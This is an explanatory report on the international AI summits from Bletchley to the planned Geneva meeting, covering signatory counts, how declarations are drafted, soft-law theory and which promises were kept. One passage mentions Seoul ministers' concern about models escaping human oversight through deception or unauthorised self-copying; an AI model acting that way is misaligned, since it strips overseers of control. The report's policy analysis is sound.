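# How the outcomes of AI summits reach law and public debate

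## The AI summits and the terms needed to follow them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland is preparing the next. Each summit so far has ended with a declaration, a text in which governments set out shared aims, and at some summits companies that build AI have also made promises. Ninety countries have now endorsed the February 2026 declaration, including the United States and China. In opinion polls, large majorities say they want governments to regulate AI. Yet little binding law on the most capable AI systems has followed.

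The contrast is understandable. A declaration creates no legal duty, so a legislature or regulator has to write any binding rules afterwards, under domestic pressures that were absent at the summit. People who tell pollsters they favour regulation may never have heard of the summits, or may care much more about other issues, such as their rent.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The first summit was held at Bletchley Park, an English country house. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists twenty-eight countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost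 a year after the summit.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit six months after Bletchley. The summit has two signatory counts because leaders and ministers signed different texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which had an annex on cooperation in safety science, on 21 May 2024. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer and more technical ministerial statement. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) contains the declaration, annex and ministerial statement.

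Participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gave 58, and reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed. A few days later, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) reported 61 countries. The difference may be due to late signatories or to a count that included organisations as well as states.

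This mixing happened in New Delhi. When the summit closed on 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of 86 countries and two international organisations; Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported his figures under a headline about 88 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the Indian government's total to 91 on 24 February, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Two days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave the total as 89 countries and the EU, leaving out the second organisation. By 31 May, the list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contained 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development,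 a UN agency.

| Summit | Host | Official theme | Main document | Endorsements and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023); 29 and the EU (23 October 2024) |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministerial Statement: 27 and the EU (22 May 2024) |
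| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025); 61 countries in a press count (14 February 2025) |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries and 2 organisations (21 February 2026); 90 and 2 (31 May 2026) |
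| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet | None yet |

The last column does not measure the strength of the commitments. The Bletchley list records who attended, the Seoul Declaration was a text for a small group of leaders, and India kept accepting signatures for weeks. More countries now take part, which matters in itself, but that does not mean they have promised more. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the New Delhi week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

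The subject of the summits has also changed. At Bletchley, governments built their joint agenda around frontier AI risk. In Seoul they made safety, innovation and inclusivity equal goals. In Paris they turned to digital divides, energy use and the labour market, with a short paragraph on trust and safety that commended the two earlier summits. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains the word "frontier". The New Delhi text also doesn't contain the word "safety", and refers to security and trust instead. A legislator who wants to cite a summit text in support of a law on frontier AI therefore has to go back to those from 2023 and 2024.

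Geneva may depart further from the pattern. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government has dropped the meeting of heads of state and government to save money, and hopes for partnerships, specific projects and common roadmaps. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the budget at about six million Swiss francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, former director of the physics laboratory CERN, as the Swiss delegate. Safety is back on the programme as one of two priorities. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists these as AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

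The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit at a different gathering, the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu*. The Dialogue is separate from the summit series, although the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to starting such a dialogue. The UN General Assembly created it, and every government has an equal seat, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) explains, whereas a summit depends on its host. One of the two chairs counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026). The second session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, according to 王 and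 陈's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Universal membership makes agreement harder. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, who called agreement among the 193 member states "almost impossible". She also urged governments and companies to act on child protection without waiting for a global framework. Like the summits, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and leaves rule-making to others.

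### Six terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and it also covers narrower systems that could cause similar harm. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was an obvious example in November 2023. Because of the word "today's", the category changes with every major release without any amendment to the text. This is convenient in a declaration but would be a problem in a statute, because a company must be able to tell whether the law applies to its model. The ministers in Seoul saw this problem and planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe.

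A *summit declaration* is a text that governments endorse at a summit; it states shared aims and creates no legal duty. The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration, for example, describe the guidelines and principles from the summit as "voluntary and non-binding". A government that endorses such a text and then does nothing has broken no law, though it may face questions at the next summit.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company or a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised, among other things, to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for finding severe risks in their models and responding to them. A voluntary commitment is often easier to check than a declaration, which also has no legal force, because a named company has promised a particular act, such as publishing a document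 that outsiders can look for. In their declaration, the leaders in Seoul only "note" these promises and do not adopt them.

*Soft law* is the wider category of anything that guides conduct without being legally binding, including declarations, voluntary commitments, codes, principles and many technical standards. One example is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, which the G7 group of rich democracies drew up in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. The Seoul leaders undertook to support its use. A customer may still require compliance with such a code in a contract, a government may make it a condition of public purchasing, and the drafters of a later statute may copy its wording.

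*Binding law* is a statute, regulation or treaty that creates duties a court or regulator can enforce. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with one such treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Those obligations were already decades old, and the ministers added none for AI.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government may sincerely favour safety and still rank it below access to computers.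 People who write to the UN about AI already care about the subject, so the example doesn't show how much it matters to voters at large, for whom it competes with prices, housing and health care.

### Two routes from a summit to a rule

AI summits cannot make law. What their participants agree must reach a body that can, through governments and companies or through the press and the public.

The route through governments and companies starts with the text agreed at a summit. At Bletchley the signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in their own countries, which they recognised might differ. Officials and companies then have to put these aims into practice. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and in Seoul ministers planned for these institutes to share evaluation datasets and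 work on common testing guidelines. Companies publish their frameworks and run their own tests. This work produces what legislative drafters need, such as a definition of severe risk, a testing method, or a document that a regulator could ask to see. Finally, a legislature may write some of it into law, as the EU did for general-purpose models in its AI Act of 2024, though such an act also has other, older sources.

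Part of a summit's outcome can be lost at every stage. A government can use a phrase like "as appropriate", which occurs in several of the summit texts, to avoid acting. A company can reinterpret its promise, and a bill can fail in committee.

The other route starts with journalists, who decide whether to cover a summit and which aspect to stress. Their coverage gives readers some facts and an impression of which issues are important. Legislators watch polls, letters and election results, and judge whether work on an AI bill would win them support, lose them support or go unnoticed. Very little of a declaration's content need reach the public or legislators this way. People who read only the headlines learned from Deccan Chronicle that 88 countries had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, and from The Brussels Times that the United States had stayed out of the one in Paris. They did not learn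 what AI companies would now have to do, and the declarations had imposed no obligations on the companies.

The routes meet in the legislature, where a bill usually needs something from each to pass. Officials and companies can supply workable wording, but legislators easily set aside a carefully drafted bill for more urgent business if no voter asks about it. Public concern can supply the urgency, but without workable wording it may lead only to hearings and speeches, or to a law about some other part of AI.

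### Text and law, experts and public

The first of two gaps is between what governments endorse and what anyone can enforce. For example, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. To turn that sentence into law, a drafter would have to decide which developers it covers and for which models, what they must publish and by when, who checks, and what happens to a developer who refuses. The sentence specifies none of these things, and governments could disagree with each other or with an industry over any of them.

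The other gap is between what specialists discuss and what most people follow. The Seoul ministers wrote about models that might help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and about models that might escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. At the opening of the UN Dialogue two years later, Donmez reported mainly on harm to children and on sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people. These harms are serious, and the UN's own leaders raised them. But someone who follows AI through such reports may have firm views on chatbots and children and no view on how a laboratory should test a model before release.

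"Regulation" can mean different things in a poll and in a summit text. A legislator who gives voters exactly what they asked for might pass a strict law on deepfakes and leave the rules for frontier AI unchanged.

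## How a summit declaration is written and why it stays general

Much of the difference between a summit declaration and a law arises while officials are drafting the declaration, weeks before the summit. The host chooses the theme and circulates a draft, other governments ask for changes, and any government that dislikes the result can decline to sign. By the time the leaders arrive, there is usually little left to negotiate.

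### From the host's draft to the signatures

The host has the most influence at the start. It has typically decided whom to invite, and each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Heads of government leave most of the bargaining to personal representatives, known as sherpas.

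These negotiations are confidential, but the European Union documents its part in them because the European Commission seeks the member states' consent even for a text without legal force. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the dates for the Paris summit. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the member states that it wanted to endorse the summit's statements and that these would be non-binding. On 2 December the Council, in which national governments meet, authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission showed officials successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected written comments and submitted a final version on 4 February. The statements' non-binding status was therefore settled almost twelve weeks before the summit and eight weeks before the member states discussed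 a draft.

All the member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy attached a reservation saying that it did not yet know enough about the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", one of the few concrete projects in the statement, and would decide later whether to join.

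Even then, the wording could change. In the version of 7 February, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants say that they "have worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. In the final statement they only "take notes" of discussions in other forums. This small change replaced a claim about the participants' own work with an acknowledgement of what others were doing. The documents do not show who wanted it.

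The drafting for New Delhi was quicker. A Council document of 15 January 2026, reproduced in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), announced the Commission's plan to negotiate, again under the procedure for non-binding instruments. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) dates from 10 February, six days before the summit opened. Apart from blanks for the number and names of the countries, only a few spelling and grammar corrections separate it from the adopted text, which is reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) records that the EU then moved to approve the declaration in writing. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration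 to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) went to delegations on 13 February.

A week later, the Indian IT minister still declined to tell reporters what the declaration contained. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said of the signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. TIME also found few details of the declaration as the summit closed. The European officials had held the wording for ten days by then, so only the list of signatories was still open.

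Some earlier bargaining may have affected the declaration's substance. The advisory firm DGA Group writes in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and guidance, became a "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The firm suspects external pressure but offers no documents. The draft of 10 February already has the new name, so any such change came before that date.

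Other governments cannot outvote one that dislikes the draft. That government can press for changes, attach a reservation, as Italy did, or decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. A host who wants many signatories therefore has a reason to remove whatever the most reluctant government objects to.

### The four texts side by side

The table compares the Bletchley text published by the UK Government, the three Seoul texts published by the Australian Government, the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi Declaration.

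| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative verbs | "affirm", "encourage", "resolve" | "recognize", "intend", "plan" | "recognize", "commend", "note" | "recognize", "take note", "acknowledge" |
| Named risks | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, problems of control; "catastrophic" harm | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Threats to information integrity; market concentration; inequality | Demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources; unspecified "security aspects" |
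| Deadlines | None | One aim: proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Review mechanism | None; a further meeting in 2024 | None; leaders "intend" to report progress on safety science | None; a list of later events for follow-up | None; "continued cooperation" |
| Reference to law | National policies, which may differ with "applicable legal frameworks" | Frameworks in each jurisdiction; weapons conventions; human rights law | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law | Respect for national laws and sovereignty |

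None of these verbs creates a duty, but they differ in strength. A government that resolves or plans to do something has at least said what it intends to do. To "take note" of something is much weaker. Under a 2001 UN General Assembly decision, the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The AI summits are not UN meetings, but the diplomats who draft for them know the convention. The New Delhi signatories use the phrase six times, for a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI and several other initiatives, which lets a government endorse the declaration without joining any of them. According to DGA Group, the EU reportedly did something similar when it endorsed the text but withheld support for projects it thought duplicated UN work.

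The word "voluntary" does not appear in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It appears once in the Paris statement, in a reference to the promises from the two earlier summits, and ten times in the New Delhi Declaration. The repetition has no legal effect, but it makes the declaration harder to cite in support of a statute, because an opponent of the statute can quote the same page.

The Seoul ministers came closest to something a legislative drafter could use. They listed criteria for judging how dangerous a model is, including its capabilities, safeguards, resistance to attack, foreseeable misuse and deployment setting. They also set the only date in the four summits' texts, though they hedged this twice by stating "the ambition" of developing "proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Still, anyone could check in February 2025 whether such proposals existed. The Paris statement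 does not mention thresholds.

A smaller group doesn't seem to explain this precision, since the Seoul leaders' declaration, with eleven signatories, is vaguer than the ministerial statement, with twenty-eight. The ministers had the narrower job of finding "actionable items" for goals the leaders had already accepted. The absence of Brazil, Ireland and China from the ministerial list may also have mattered.

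### From safety to action to impact

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the theme changed from safety to diffusion, adoption and development. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Bletchley signatories addressed public services, food security and the UN's development goals before frontier risk in their declaration.

The simplest explanation is that each host wanted a summit about its own concerns. France chose five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India chose seven "chakras", or pillars, including the trustworthiness of AI systems. Velasco and colleagues add that the first hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might not share to the same degree.

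Most of the countries that joined after 2024 also have no frontier developer to regulate, so they would have had little to do under a declaration about testing frontier models and little to gain from it. They have a more obvious interest in cheap access to computing power. On this view, the new themes are to be expected once the summits invite most of the world, and it would be odd to call them a retreat.

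Critics suspect that declarations stay general because of pressure from the AI industry and the US government. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued that the wide endorsement in New Delhi, above all by the United States, showed an "AI-industry approved" agenda (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). DGA Group's account of the renamed commons would fit this suspicion, but it is only one account.

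In May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to the "AI Action Summit", so his administration cannot have caused the first change of theme. The hosts and the longer guest list explain that change better. Outside pressure is at least a plausible explanation for the wording in New Delhi, because a host focused on development has no need to avoid the word "safety".

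Another, more benign possibility is that the work on safety moved elsewhere. Nine countries and the EU had formed a network of AI safety institutes and equivalent bodies, and scientists were preparing an international report on the risks. Officials who can discuss test methods in a specialised network may not need a paragraph about them in a leaders' declaration. But legislators outside the network would hardly know it existed, and a declaration is the document they are most likely to see.

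### An illustrative example: five governments and one text

Invented numbers make the effect of seeking every signature easier to see. Suppose five governments negotiate a text about frontier developers, and its strictness can be measured from 0 to 10. Each government has a limit above which it will not sign, and the limits are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1.

If all five governments must sign, the text can have a strictness of only 1. Without the most reluctant government, the other four could agree on 3, and the three most willing could agree on 6. The third column below multiplies the number of signatories by the strictness to give a crude measure of what each text achieves.

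| Governments that sign | Strictest text they all accept | Governments × strictness | Developers × strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

By this measure the group of three does best, with 18, and the unanimous text does worst. A host who counts only signatures would still choose the unanimous text.

The last column assumes instead that there are twenty frontier developers, sixteen in the country of the most reluctant government and one in each of the others. The score depends on how many developers a text covers, so the unanimous text scores 20 × 1 = 20 and beats the group of three's text, which covers only three developers and scores 3 × 6 = 18. The two would tie if the reluctant government hosted fourteen developers instead of sixteen. Frontier AI is in roughly this position because most of the leading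 companies are in the United States and China. A strict agreement without those two countries would miss most of the companies it was meant to cover.

The unanimous text scores higher only if a strictness of 1 has some value. If all twenty developers already meet that standard without an agreement, only strictness above 1 should count, so the unanimous text scores 0 and the group of three scores 3 × 5 = 15. The group might do better still if it applied its rule to every model sold in its markets, since some of the sixteen developers would then have to comply even though their governments had not signed.

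### Why governments choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, offer the standard account of why a government might prefer a text without legal force. They describe international rules along three dimensions: how far a rule obliges states, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law is strong on all of these. Soft law begins wherever states weaken one or more of them. A summit declaration is close to the soft end on every dimension, although the Seoul ministers moved some way towards precision. (Snidal is also one of the main co-authors of the memo on the future of the summits.)

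According to Abbott and Snidal, hard law takes longer to negotiate than soft law because lawyers examine each word and parliaments may have to ratify the result. It also has what they call "sovereignty costs". These can be modest, as when a state accepts an outcome it would not have chosen, or serious, as when it hands authority over a sensitive matter to an outside body. Soft law reduces both problems and makes compromise easier between states with different interests and unequal power. When nobody knows how a problem will develop, a soft agreement also lets states learn before they bind themselves.

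The last reason, uncertainty, fits Bletchley well. The signatories said that nobody fully understood the capabilities of frontier models, and few governments would have wanted to put a testing standard into a treaty that month. But if uncertainty were the main reason, the texts should have become more precise as knowledge accumulated. They did for six months, then became less precise. The difficulty of bargaining among many governments, and the wish of some of them to keep their freedom to act, better explain the Paris and New Delhi texts.

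In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with treaties because they have promised only what they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded from states' high compliance that enforcement matters little. The three measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement can therefore have perfect compliance and almost no depth, as the unanimous text in the example does when its strictness merely matches existing practice.

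A state will keep a promise only while it would lose at least as much from other states' retaliation as it would gain by breaking the promise while they keep theirs. The more a promise demands, the more a state gains by breaking it, and so the stronger the punishment must be. The punishment for ignoring a summit declaration is embarrassment at the next summit, and perhaps not even that if a new government is in office. A declaration will therefore probably hold only for promises that demand little. A government might well keep a promise to encourage tests that its companies already run, but a promise to block the sale of a profitable model that fails a test would need a stronger punishment for breaking it.

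### The refusal in Paris and the consensus in New Delhi

On this theory, it is hard to explain why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. A government that wanted to look cooperative could have signed without taking on any legal obligation, as China did. The two governments evidently saw some other drawback to signing.

Their public statements suggest that the two governments had different concerns. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The example with five governments does not cover the British complaint, because no government in it refuses a text for being too weak. Real governments also care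 what a text is about and whose project it seems to support. Some observers thought that Britain simply did not want to break with the United States, and the stated reasons do not rule that out.

The New Delhi Declaration was easier for Washington to accept than the Paris statement, apparently because of what it left out. The Paris participants had backed the UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and had called for a "global reflection" that would take in human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. The New Delhi text contains none of this, nor the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were both in the title of the Paris statement. Brookings reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures of global governance. This is close to what Abbott and Snidal would predict, since the sovereignty cost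 lay in the UN process and the American objection ended once that process was dropped from the text.

Other things had changed as well. The day before the summit text came out, the United States signed a bilateral declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Brookings also reports that American officials used the week to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. The United States therefore had a commercial reason to be polite to its host, whatever the declaration contained. Two summits are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

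As one would expect from the example, the declaration has the most signatories and the least content on severe risks. Its broad endorsement therefore cannot show that the signatories had come to agree about frontier AI.

### A first stage or a substitute

Defenders of general declarations often cite the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but they set no dated cuts in any chemical. Two and a half years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for halving consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons and restricted trade with countries that did not join. If negotiators had insisted on those terms in 1985, they might have reached no agreement. The convention gave governments regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, which they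 could use when the evidence grew stronger.

The first two AI summits fit this pattern fairly well. The Seoul texts were more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, and companies added promises. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular meetings turned early discussions into firmer commitments, and that other initiatives, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, built on them. A legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI in 2026 has definitions and precedents, some of them from weak texts, that did not exist in 2022.

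But the Vienna Convention was a treaty that bound its parties, however lightly, and committed them to keep meeting under fixed rules. The AI summits have no fixed membership and no procedure for adding to a declaration. Ozone diplomacy also had a narrow subject. Velasco and colleagues credit part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, whereas the AI summits widened theirs after the second meeting. Two months after the convention was signed, scientists also published the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which gave governments an unplanned push. Governments that sign a general text may have to wait a long time for a similar push.

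The opposing view is that declarations do harm because they satisfy the demand for action without requiring any company to change. A minister asked about the dangers of AI can truthfully reply that the government has just joined some ninety others in a declaration. Meanwhile, officials who might have prepared a bill have spent the winter negotiating the declaration's wording. Kak called the New Delhi text "another round of generic voluntary promises". Its signatories also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", so a government that opposes legislation can cite the declaration as support for leaving the matter to companies.

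Proving that the declarations displaced legislation would require knowing what governments would have done without the summits. Few governments are likely to have had a frontier AI bill ready and dropped it because of a declaration, and the EU adopted its AI Act in the middle of the series. Still, on the first-stage reading, each text should add something to the last, and this has not happened since Seoul. That reading fits the declarations of 2023 and 2024 much better than those of the two years after.

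### Smaller groups

Most reform proposals would keep a wide summit and put a smaller, more serious meeting inside it. Bletchley set a precedent when all the invited governments endorsed the declaration on the first day and a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing on the second. Velasco and colleagues would make this arrangement permanent. Their Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. It might include the EU and fifteen countries, among them the United States, China, India and the United Kingdom, with leading AI companies as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and deal with public-interest uses of AI.

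They would also provide continuity between summits. Past, present and future hosts would work together under a multi-year plan, and Track 1 countries would choose hosts two years ahead. A small core staff would stay on between summits, and officials would meet in that time to check progress on earlier promises. The memo concedes that a select group invites criticism as a rich countries' club. The observer seats for companies also deserve some scrutiny because two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, though it is hard to see how governments could discuss testing frontier models without the people who build them.

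DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, is more hopeful about the United Nations. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), it calls for the UN dialogue and its scientific panel to develop common safety frameworks, measurable indicators and rules on transparency. Indicators would be useful even without enforcement, because they would make inaction visible. But universal membership makes it harder to get the most reluctant government to agree, and the governments that removed precise language from a summit text can also object to a precise indicator.

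The way a small group is chosen also matters. In a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states reach deeper agreements when those most willing to cooperate start alone and admit others as their preferences converge. Track 1 would instead select mainly by capability. It would cover nearly all the frontier developers, but it would include the governments with the most to lose from strict rules, and in the example a group with the fifth government in it never gets beyond a strictness of 1. A group of the most willing governments can write a strict text, but most of the companies it is meant for are based outside its members' countries.

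The United States and China form the smallest group selected by capability. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November, so there is little to judge yet beyond the announcements.

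The case for such talks is that the limits in the example could change. If the US government resists strict rules partly because it fears that Chinese developers would ignore them, and the Chinese government has the same fear about American developers, each might accept stricter rules once it could check what the other was doing. Neither can get that assurance from a declaration with ninety signatories. Two governments can also discuss matters that the summits leave out. A footnote to the Paris draft limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, however, had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence agreement was also non-binding, but it was more definite than anything in the four summit texts.

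A bilateral deal would have its own drawbacks. Other governments would have no say, including those whose citizens use the models every day, and the two largest powers might agree on rules that mainly protect their own companies. The deal would also depend on relations between two governments that quarrel about trade and chips. If it produced a limit or a test, each government would still have to impose it on developers at home, in the United States probably through Congress, which a summit declaration also has to reach.

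## Which summit promises were kept

Checking whether a promise was kept requires knowing who made it, what they promised and, ideally, by when they would do it. Most sentences in the summit declarations include none of these details. The table lists seven promises from Bletchley and Seoul that are specific enough to check, at least roughly. It has none from Paris or New Delhi, where governments made few testable promises about frontier AI.

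| Promise | Made by | Due | Delivered by October 2026 | How one can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models to government testing before release | Four developers, Bletchley, 2023 | No date | Late, and only partly visible | Press reports, company statements |
| Produce a shared scientific report on advanced AI | Governments, Bletchley and Seoul | Full edition before the Paris summit | Yes, in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026 | Both editions are public |
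| Support safety institutes and link them in a network | 10 countries and the EU, Seoul, 2024 | No date | Yes, with new names and partly new tasks | Official announcements, joint exercises |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU, Seoul, 2024 | Before the Paris summit | Nothing in the Paris statement | The statement is public; any drafts are not |
| Publish a frontier safety framework | 16 companies, later 20, Seoul, 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | 12 companies, not all on time | The frameworks are public |
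| Explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks | The same companies | No date | Unevenly | Safety documents, when they appear |
| Stop work on a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds | The same companies | Open-ended | No clear test yet; four leading companies have weakened their own pledges | Mostly visible only inside the company |

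Governments did best at keeping promises that needed only money and staff, and worst at keeping those that required them to agree on a definition.

### Institutes under new names

The United Kingdom and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and had a budget of $10 million. At the Seoul summit, leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" such bodies. The annex to their declaration, reproduced by the Australian Government, includes a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

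The leaders kept their promise as worded, though the wording was modest. Canada and South Korea founded institutes in November 2024, and France did so in January 2025. Australia announced its own in November 2025, eighteen months after signing. In July 2025 the network held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercise focused particularly on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. This is close to the work on common testing methods that the ministers in Seoul had planned.

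The names have changed, however. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on subjects such as algorithmic bias. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its new tasks included voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and a search for backdoors in foreign systems. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late September the president had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though both terms have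 the same legal definition for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The network also dropped the word "safety" in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as its coordinator.

Neither body has "safety" in its name any more, but the promise has not lapsed, since both still exist and still evaluate models. The American one, however, must now also resist what the administration regards as overreach by foreign regulators. That is hard to reconcile with the leaders' aim in Seoul of using shared science to "guide and align" their policies.

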